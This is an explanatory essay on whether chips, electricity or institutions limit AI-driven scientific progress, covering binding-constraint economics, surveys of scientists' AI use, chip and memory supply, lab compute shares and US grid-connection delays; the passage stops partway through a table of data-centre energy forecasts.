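# Compute, energy or institutions: what limits scientific progress driven by AI

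## What it means for a constraint to bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the desk work of scientific research, such as reading papers, writing code, running calculations, drafting manuscripts and proposing hypotheses, usually faster and more cheaply than people can. Research needs other things too, and economists, AI companies and scientists disagree about which of them now limits progress most. Some point to the supply of AI chips, the electricity to run them, or the money to pay for both. Others point to governments that decide who may use the strongest systems. Still others think the main limits are mostly outside computing, in laboratory experiments that take months or years, or in the institutions of science, meaning the bodies and rules that fund, approve, review, publish and reward research.

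The claims that compute, energy or institutions limit AI-driven scientific progress are each claims about a binding constraint. The term comes from linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan when resources are limited. In *Linear programming* (2019), lecture notes from the University of Lisbon, a constraint binds when the best plan meets it exactly. If the best plan leaves some of a resource unused, adding more of that resource would not improve the plan.

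Several constraints can bind at once in this strict sense, so the definition is of limited help in deciding what to fix. Development economists faced the same problem in poor countries, where schools, roads, credit and courts may all be deficient. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a decision tree for finding which deficiency holds growth back most. The premise, as Rodrik put it in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, is that "not all constraints bind equally".

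For AI and science, the binding constraint is therefore most usefully defined by ranking inputs, as the one for which a small increase would raise output most, while increases in the others would do little. Comparing how much output would rise if each input alone grew by 10% identifies it. The comparison uses percentages because one chip and one technician are not comparable units, and percentages put them on a common scale.

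An input can be indispensable without binding. A laboratory cannot produce anything without electricity, but if it already has a steady supply, a tenth more adds nothing. The ranking also leaves out cost, so if a tenth more of the binding input is very expensive, a funder may do better to buy more of the second-ranked input. Sometimes two inputs rank equally, in which case there is no single bottleneck.

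### Two outputs, two possible constraints

The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the output, and the debate about AI and science involves two of them.

A constraint can limit the growth of AI capability, meaning how quickly the best systems improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI developers produce this growth. Better algorithms come from human researchers, existing AI systems and compute, the calculating capacity of AI chips. Developers use some of that compute to test new methods (experimental compute) and some to run trained models (inference compute). They then combine the algorithms with data and more compute, for training, to produce a more capable model. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between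 2019 and 2026.

The other output is the flow of validated scientific results from existing AI. A model's suggestion is only a candidate until it is validated, meaning that a proof, measurement or trial has shown it to be right.

Suppose a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models, has more promising ideas than chips to test them on. Ten percent more chips would let it finish its next model sooner. Meanwhile, a hospital research group has used an existing model to list 200 candidate drugs but can test only ten a year. Ten percent more testing capacity would let the group test one more drug each year, while ten percent more chips would just lengthen the list. Both situations can exist at once, so someone who calls compute the bottleneck and someone who calls experiments the bottleneck may not disagree.

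The outputs do affect each other. A better model may choose better candidates, making each of the hospital's ten tests more valuable. The outputs also compete for chips, because a chip used to answer a biologist's question can't test a new training method at the same time. But progress in one may not carry over to the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because AI systems could become much better at optimising the benchmarks of AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work.

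### The stages of research

Research uses different inputs at different stages. The stages below are simplified, and the inputs listed are the main ones for a laboratory science.

| Stage | What comes out | What it mainly consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A picture of what others know and have tried | Researchers' time, access to papers and data, inference compute |
| Hypotheses | A candidate explanation or design | Expert judgement, inference compute |
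| Design | A plan for a test that could prove the candidate wrong | Expert judgement, simulation, knowledge of the equipment, sometimes ethical approval |
| Experiment | Data | Instruments, materials, technicians, patients or field sites, calendar time |
| Analysis | An estimate or a pattern | Code, compute, statistical skill |
| Validation | Grounds for believing the result | Repeat experiments, trials, proof-checking, expert attention |
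| Publication | A public record | The time of authors, referees and editors |
| Use | A drug, machine or method in service | Regulatory approval, capital, factories, trained users |

Inference compute can supply much of what is needed for reading, forming hypotheses and analysis. It can help to plan an experiment, but it cannot make a cell culture grow faster. Fields also differ in how much of the table applies to them. A pure mathematician can ignore the experiment row, while in clinical medicine the experiments can take most of a decade.

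The stages of research don't always run in order. Researchers go back to the hypothesis stage when a result fails validation, and a surprising measurement may start a new project. Speeding up the early stages therefore creates more work in the later ones. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report from a survey of scientists that the bottleneck is already moving towards physical experiments and validation.

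### Where scientists use AI now

A detailed record of AI use across these stages comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, from biology to mathematics. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. The scientists were in an OpenAI programme that gives people at research universities free access to the company's strongest models (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*).

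Participants sent the 580,186 scientific messages in the sample between August 20 and September 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and acquiring knowledge took up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication took up 26.9%. Requests for the model to do a whole piece of research on its own made up 0.4%. To protect privacy, a program sorted the messages into categories and the researchers saw only its labels, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. The shares are also a poor guide to hours of work replaced, because a single request for analysis code may replace more work than ten questions about a paper.

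Scientists often followed up on the model's answers. Liao and colleagues counted a follow-up whenever the next scientific message in the same conversation came within seven days and asked for clarification, checking or revision. The average follow-up rate was 31.8%. It reached 38% for writing and 34% for research software, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Within the same kind of task, requests that called for more expertise drew more follow-ups. This measure is only a rough proxy for validation, because it misses checks made at the bench or against a textbook and includes requests that only ask for a shorter paragraph.

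OpenAI also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken 1.9 times as long on average without AI. 智东西 reports that the figure was 2.83 for writing research software and 1.35 for research administration. It also reports that 45.4% of respondents named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most commonly named one. These are self-assessments by people who had applied for the tool. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objects, in Xu Yue's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

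The survey question closest to the issue of binding constraints asked respondents what limits their research. They could choose up to three answers, and EconoTimes reports that 51.8% selected limited time or staffing, 43.8% limited funding and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. About half therefore still felt short of time or staff, even though they had free use of a frontier model. Either the model does not yet supply enough labour, or it supplies a different kind from the kind they lack. Because respondents had free access and raised usage limits, their answers would hardly reveal a shortage of inference compute among scientists in general.

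Researchers seem to use a rival product somewhat differently. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis took 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary chat product and 48.1% in the coding tool, while writing took 32.0% in the chat product. Researchers made little use of Claude for generating ideas and collecting data, the two activities that respondents to an accompanying survey ranked as most important. The two companies counted different units and drew their categories differently, so the gap between "mostly reading and writing" and "mostly analysis and writing" may not mean much, but in both analyses most AI use was for work that a person can do at a desk.

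### Complements, substitutes and a formula

Whether a surge of cheap desk work can raise the output of science depends on how well it stands in for everything else. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas can replace oil in heating a house. They are complements if each needs the other, as a lock needs a key. Most pairs lie somewhere in between, and economists often describe the range with one equation, the constant-elasticity formula:

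Y = (a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K and L are the quantities of two inputs, and a is a weight between zero and one. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1−r). When r is negative, this elasticity is below one and the inputs are complements in the sense that matters for bottlenecks.

To see why, suppose L grows without limit while K stays fixed. If r is negative, L^r equals one divided by L raised to a positive power, so it shrinks towards zero. The second term in the bracket therefore vanishes, leaving (a·K^r)^(1/r), which simplifies to a^(1/r)·K. Output approaches that value but never passes it, however much L there is, so only more K can raise the limit.

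Suppose a bakery has ovens (K) and bakers (L), both at an index of 100, with a = 0.5 and r = −1. Output is then also 100. Adding 10% more of either input raises output by 4.8%, so neither is the bottleneck. If the number of bakers rises tenfold, to 1,000, output rises to only 182, and no number of bakers could raise it above 200. Another 10% more bakers would then raise output by 0.8%, while 10% more ovens would raise it by 9%. The number of ovens hasn't changed, but ovens have become the binding constraint because bakers are now abundant.

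The value of r has a very large effect at the extremes but little effect near the starting point. Throughout the table, K is 1 and a is 0.5.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output if L doubles | Output if L rises tenfold | Ceiling as L grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | None |
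| 1 | Infinite | 1.50 | 5.5 | None |

(At r = 0 the formula itself breaks down, and economists use its limiting form, K^a·L^(1−a).)

When one input doubles, output in an economy with a hard ceiling at 32 differs by about one percent from output in an economy with no ceiling, less than most data could detect. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that economists often estimate r from data in which the ratio of the two inputs varies only about twofold, while arguments about AI tend to involve increases of a thousandfold or more. The value of r for AI research remains in dispute. Science also has more than two inputs, and growth models with weak links extend the same logic to a long chain of tasks. Weak links are stages so slow that speeding up the others gains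 little.

### Four tests

Nobody can run the experiment of adding a tenth to each input of world science. Growth economists have the same problem with national economies, so they rely on indirect evidence. For instance, *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, uses four principles of "differential diagnosis" to decide whether a country's main obstacle is the skill of its workforce. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) call their guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a "mindbook" instead of a manual because the diagnosis takes judgement. Four similar tests suit AI and science.

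Prices are the most direct sign that an input binds, because people who want more of it should be willing to pay well above what it costs to produce. A bakery short of ovens would pay a lot for a second-hand one and nothing extra for another baker. But a high price may also come from a monopoly or a speculative boom, and it reflects what people with money want, which may be chips for advertising rather than for chemistry. Some inputs to science have no price to observe. Journals, for example, seldom pay referees.

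Where prices cannot rise, a shortage tends to appear as a queue, while the other inputs sit idle. Finished chips sitting in a warehouse for lack of a power connection would be evidence that electricity is the binding constraint, rather than chips. A freezer full of untested compounds would suggest that the constraint is experiments. Attempts to work around a shortage are also evidence, such as a company building its own generator. A queue for something free is weaker evidence, because people will wait for something of little value if they lose nothing by joining.

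The third test is to look at what happened when the input changed, for example when a government doubled a research budget, an export ban cut off a supply of chips, or a new instrument multiplied the number of measurements in a field. If output moved soon afterwards, and by a similar proportion, the input was probably binding. This test is the closest to the imaginary tenth, and good cases deserve the most weight, but they are rare. Budgets often rise when a field is already promising, and a discovery may come ten years after its funding.

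Comparing fields or countries can fill some of the gaps. If experiments are the limit, AI should have advanced mathematics, which needs no laboratory, further than biology. If compute is the limit, researchers in countries with plenty of it should pull ahead of equally skilled researchers elsewhere. But fields and countries differ in many ways at once. Mathematics also has proofs that a computer can check, so a comparison with biology cannot by itself separate the effect of this advantage from that of needing no laboratory.

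### How long people have to adjust

An input that binds this year may not bind in ten years. In the week after the thousand bakers arrive, most of them have nothing to do. Within a year the owner can buy more ovens, which raises K. Given longer, someone may reorganise the work around plentiful labour, perhaps by making breads that need more kneading and less baking, which would change r. If r rose from −1 to 0, the bakery's output would rise from 182 to 316 with the same ovens and staff.

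Some evidence suggests that economies behave this way. Forethought notes that most estimates of r cover short periods and that longer-run estimates are higher, which implies weaker bottlenecks. It cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that existing equipment initially limits what an influx of labour can do, but over time people invent production methods that make better use of the extra labour. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This is conjecture, and it concerns work done almost entirely on computers.

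Some research inputs can be increased faster than others. A company can rent more computing capacity in an afternoon, but a new laboratory needs a building and a new specialist needs years of training. Some delays come from the thing being studied, and reorganising the work does not shorten them. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find and validate an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

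## The case that chips are the limit

Researchers can rent more computing capacity in an afternoon only if someone has it available, and in early 2026 hardly anyone did. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search for just 64 AI chips in which half the providers had nothing to rent.

AI developers would buy more chips than factories can make, and new factories take years to build. Because scientists increasingly work with AI models, some people argue that the chip shortage limits scientific progress too. There is strong evidence that chip supply limits the growth of AI capability, but much weaker evidence that it limits scientific results.

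### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most descend from graphics processors, so the industry calls them GPUs. Nvidia designs about half of all AI chips sold, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Designing a chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Manufacturing then has three main parts.

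The first is logic, the part that calculates. The Taiwanese company TSMC etches its circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. It depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. According to t.media, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in early 2026 that "it takes two to three years to build a new fab", or chip factory. TrendForce lists three fabs that will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the next generation of AI chips needs. They should start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028.

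The second part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. It matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters again for each one. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips takes roughly 0.9 milliseconds per step to read the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. When many users are served together, one read of the parameters serves them all, but each user's conversation also has to be stored and read. The processor therefore spends much of its time waiting for memory while writing an answer.

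SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. It takes three to five years to go from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*.

In advanced packaging, the last of the three, TSMC mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging lines are quicker to expand than fabs. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026.

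### How the tight point moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's output of each part goes into chips from four American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It infers from sales figures how many chips each company made, multiplies by the parts in each chip, and compares the result with estimated world production. By this estimate, the four used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. The supply of memory tightened instead, and in the second half of 2025 the four used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of advanced logic wafers over 2024 and 2025.

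The supply of logic wafers was easier to relax than the supply of memory, because AI chips used 11% of the world's advanced wafers but nearly all of its high-bandwidth memory. To make 10% more AI chips in 2025, chip designers would have needed about 1% more of the advanced wafers, which they could have bought by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. They would also have needed 10% more high-bandwidth memory, which had almost no other buyers to outbid.

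AI chips' high share of high-bandwidth memory is weak evidence of a shortage by itself, because manufacturers make this memory almost exclusively for AI, and AI chips would take most of it even in a glut. Part of the share's rise in 2025 came from American export controls, which shut Chinese buyers out. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

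Chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers, and memory makers can similarly divert capacity from other products, but they have already diverted much of it. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. The diversion has already raised consumer prices. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level 5G phones in India became about 30% more expensive between October and May.

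Logic chips may be the next part to run short, because new designs such as Nvidia's Rubin are moving to the 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of its capacity. In late 2025 Wei described TSMC's advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025). A supplier's estimate of unmet demand may be too high, since customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. In Longport's summary of an interview, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says the limit was packaging a few years ago, then power, then data centres, and is now chip manufacturing again. By his account, chips have been the tightest input for only part of the AI boom.

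### Prices and queues in 2026

Rents for Nvidia's H100 rose in early 2026, although most observers had expected them to keep falling because Nvidia has sold much better chips since releasing it in 2022. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis is not a neutral observer, since it sells market data and helps AI labs find chips to rent, but its index draws on more than 100 market participants, and Epoch independently put the rise in GPU rental prices at about 30% by May. The latest price, an average of $2.73 per H100-hour on November 3, comes from a vendor, the computing marketplace Akash Network (2026). Because that is a marketplace rate and not a one-year contract price, it can't show that rents have risen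 further since March, but it gives no sign of a slump.

Memory chips sell for far more than they cost to make. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in its latest quarter, a margin of about 80% (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

Some of that gap may come from market power, since three firms make more than 90% of the world's ordinary working memory. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that these firms are holding back capacity so that prices reflect scarcity. SK Hynix's accounts are consistent with this, because the company plans to spend about 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than half of one quarter's operating profit. The shortage limits AI developers either way, but if IDC is right, how long it lasts will depend on the suppliers' strategy as well as on construction times.

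Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last vary. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported in August that memory makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation. By late October SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and expected the shortage to last through 2030. Its shareholders seem less sure. Ganglani notes that the shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, amid fears that spending on AI would slow. Fortune quotes a warning that for 60 years memory booms have ended with new factories opening at the same time and prices collapsing. The next group of memory fabs should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028.

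The shortage has limited people's use of AI products. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

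These limits are weaker evidence than the rents. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Scientific American that a subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs the company roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Heim thinks the companies prefer rationing to raising prices. Anthropic's trouble was also partly its own doing. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow. It later agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A lab with enough money could still find chips in 2026.

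### Who uses the world's AI chips

Anthropic could do so because frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which has disclosed how much electric power its data centres can draw. This capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch used the specifications of the chips OpenAI was probably using to convert the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 imply a similar number. The estimate for Anthropic is rougher. It combines an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's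 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, with reports of Anthropic's cloud bills and the known size of one large Amazon site.

Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It allowed three months for installation, which leaves about 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the figures for individual labs in September. The shares in the last column are each lab's estimate divided by 16 million.

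| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

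The five labs together account for about 38% of running chip capacity. If installation takes six months instead of three, only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the labs' share rises to 51%. The remaining chips do work such as choosing what people see on social media, running smaller companies' models and generating images.

In May, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's total compute was growing threefold. At those rates, the two labs' share grows by a third each year. Starting from 20%, it would pass 80% after 4.8 years, in late 2030.

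Newer data suggest that chip supply will tighten sooner. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth in total capacity slows to the same rate, the headroom will shrink considerably faster.

| Who | Starting share | Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 80% |
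|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 2.5× | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| All five labs | 38% | 4× | 3× | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| All five labs | 38% | 4× | 2.5× | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The results depend heavily on small differences between growth rates, so none of these rows is a forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending in November was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar has tended to buy more computation every year. But the slowdown in the growth of the world's computing capacity may be just a lull between generations of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's fleet at the end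 of 2025.

A leading lab can increase its compute faster than the chip industry increases production as long as it can outbid other users for chips. Once there is little left to outbid for, the labs as a group can grow only as fast as chip production, unless somebody pays for a much faster expansion. If a planned model needs 16 times as much compute as today's best, a lab that quadruples its compute every year could train it in two years, while one that grows 2.5-fold a year would need about three. Better algorithms would shorten both times.

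Chips also limit the search for better algorithms. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch's earlier work suggests that most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. More chips would therefore let a lab try more ideas as well as build bigger models. This is a strong case that chips limit the growth of AI capability, and it gets stronger as the headroom shrinks.

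### From chips to science

Estimates of compute by company don't separate out scientific use, but its size can be roughly calculated. The 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's programme each sent about nine scientific messages a day. Suppose ten million scientists did the same, and each message involved 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They would need about a million output tokens a second. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's latest chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce 20 billion a second for requests of that length, using Kimi K2.6. Even if a frontier model needed a hundred times as much compute for each message, the scientists' messages would use only about half a percent of those chips' capacity.

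Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, need far more computing capacity because they keep a long record of their work in memory. When the input is 128,000 tokens long, the same chips can produce only about 500 million output tokens a second. If each of the ten million scientists kept one agent running at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch assumes users will accept, they would need 350 million tokens a second, or 70% of the capacity. Scientists who use AI mostly for reading and writing barely strain the supply of chips, but if they all ran agents around the clock, they would compete with every other industry for that supply.

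Most specialised scientific models take little computing to train compared with the models of frontier labs. DeepMind trained the 2021 version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about eleven days on 128 processor cores. Simulations of climate or turbulence, by contrast, can use almost any amount of computing. But many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while recent AI chips gain much of their speed by using eight-bit or four-bit ones. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate how much the new chips help simulation. It also matters who owns the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private companies' machines had outpaced those of governments and universities.

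Epoch found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when GPUs were scarcest and AI companies were rationing their heaviest users. The share would hardly have risen sixfold in four months if the shortage were seriously holding scientists back. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge using language models, almost as many as mention specialised AI tools. However, the mathematics count may have risen partly because authors became more willing to admit using AI, and it treats a paper that mentions one chatbot conversation the same as one that used a thousand hours of agents.

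Some researchers feel the shortage directly, especially those who train their own models or run many agents on a fixed grant. At October 2025 prices, $100,000 was enough to rent an H100 for about 59,000 hours, but by March it was enough for only about 43,000. The shortage affects most others indirectly, when a lab releases its next model months later than it might have with more chips. How much that delay slows science depends on how much better the new model is at the stages where research is stuck.

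### Whether efficiency can stretch the supply

The same number of chips can also do more work each year, partly because the hardware improves. The H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's flagship of 2016, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Raw speed understates recent progress. The world's capacity to run agents, which Epoch measures by also counting memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better models and software have contributed still more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen.

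Demand for AI has so far kept growing. If it were fixed, gains on this scale would end the shortage within a year or two. In May, Epoch estimated that the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is loose because the usage figures mix large and small models, but even the newer estimate of 4.6-fold for capacity is well short of tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. Chips can remain the limit in these conditions because each extra chip does more useful work than it did a year earlier, and there is unmet demand for that work. One source of gains, the use of lower-precision numbers, is also nearly exhausted because most AI calculations already use eight or four bits.

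Frontier labs and scientists benefit from efficiency gains in different ways. A lab racing its rivals will usually put any saving into a larger model or more experiments, so it stays short of chips. A biologist who wants a model to read 5,000 papers has a fixed task that gets cheaper every year. Epoch expects a compute crunch to push ordinary users towards smaller models, but it also expects those models to match today's frontier quickly. For most scientific work, the shortage therefore makes laboratories wait longer to afford a given capability. The delay matters most where only the strongest model can do the job, or where a project needs thousands of agents at once.

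## The case that electricity is the limit

In parts of the United States, a company that has bought chips can wait longer for the electricity to run them than it takes to build a chip factory. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Another CSIS paper, *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, says that "power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how quickly companies can deploy new compute.

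Both papers concern the growth of AI capability, mainly in the United States. Strong evidence shows that connecting a large data centre to the grid is slow. It is much less clear whether power now limits AI more than chips do, and there is little sign that a lack of electricity is delaying scientific results.

### Why CSIS ranks power first

According to CSIS, data centre developers choose sites by "speed-to-power", how long it takes to get electricity to a site, and care much less about the price of power or land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait can reach seven years. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. If that is right, it is very strong evidence that electricity is a binding constraint.

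Some developers have also accepted higher running costs to avoid waiting for a better grid connection. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site, although small generators like these cost far more to run than a large power plant.

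Grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, so they count only the share of each plant's capacity that they can rely on then. PJM, the largest American grid, counts 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. A gigawatt of new solar panels therefore replaces only about 150 megawatts of retired coal. American generating capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and the mid-2020s, to 1,318 gigawatts, but when CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that effective capacity had stagnated and may have fallen. This did no harm while demand was flat, but it left almost no spare capacity for data centres.

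CSIS uses the name "Watt's Law" for a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by useful output per unit of energy, measured in tokens per joule. If available power rises by 50% and output per joule doubles, total output triples. The rule is just arithmetic, and a similar rule could be written for chips using output per chip, so it shows that power matters but not that power is scarcer than anything else.

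### What a data centre has to wait for

A large data centre needs a power plant that can serve it, power lines with spare capacity, transformers to bring the voltage down, and switchgear to cut the supply when something fails. It also needs the grid operator's agreement to connect. The waiting times below come from CSIS and Works in Progress.

| What the developer needs | Reported wait | What holds it up |
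|---|---|---|
| Connection for a data centre in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Severely constrained local power supply |
| Connection for a new power plant | 55 months at the median in 2023, under 20 in 2005 | Studies, withdrawals and network upgrades |
| New gas plant | Until 2030 or later for equipment ordered around 2025 | Turbine makers' full order books |
| Restarted nuclear reactor | 2028 for Three Mile Island | Few closed reactors are fit to restart |
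| New, smaller types of reactor | Mid-2030s for significant amounts | First-of-a-kind designs |

Transformers add to the delay. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and a wait of two years or more is common.

Money shortens these waits only slowly. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but GE, Mitsubishi and Siemens make most of the world's large turbines, and orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A rich buyer may be able to take another buyer's place in the order book, but the number of turbines stays the same until the manufacturers expand.

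It is even harder to buy a way out of the queue for a grid connection, because American grid operators handle requests first come, first served and charge almost nothing to join. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project connected, identifies the lines and substations that would overload, and quotes the developer a price for upgrading them. The utility builds the upgrades if the developer accepts. When a developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for every project behind it in the queue. Works in Progress reports that developers had withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Some had never found a customer, and others had asked to connect the same project in several places.

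The queues to connect to the grid exaggerate the shortage of electricity. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to connect to ERCOT, which supplies most of Texas and whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Nobody expects all of them to be built. But the speculative requests still delay developers who have chips on order and must wait behind them.

### How much electricity data centres use

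The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Other forecasts differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

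| Forecast | What it counts | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, earlier in 2026 | Electricity used by all data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 | The same | About half the 2030 figure | About 1,000 TWh |
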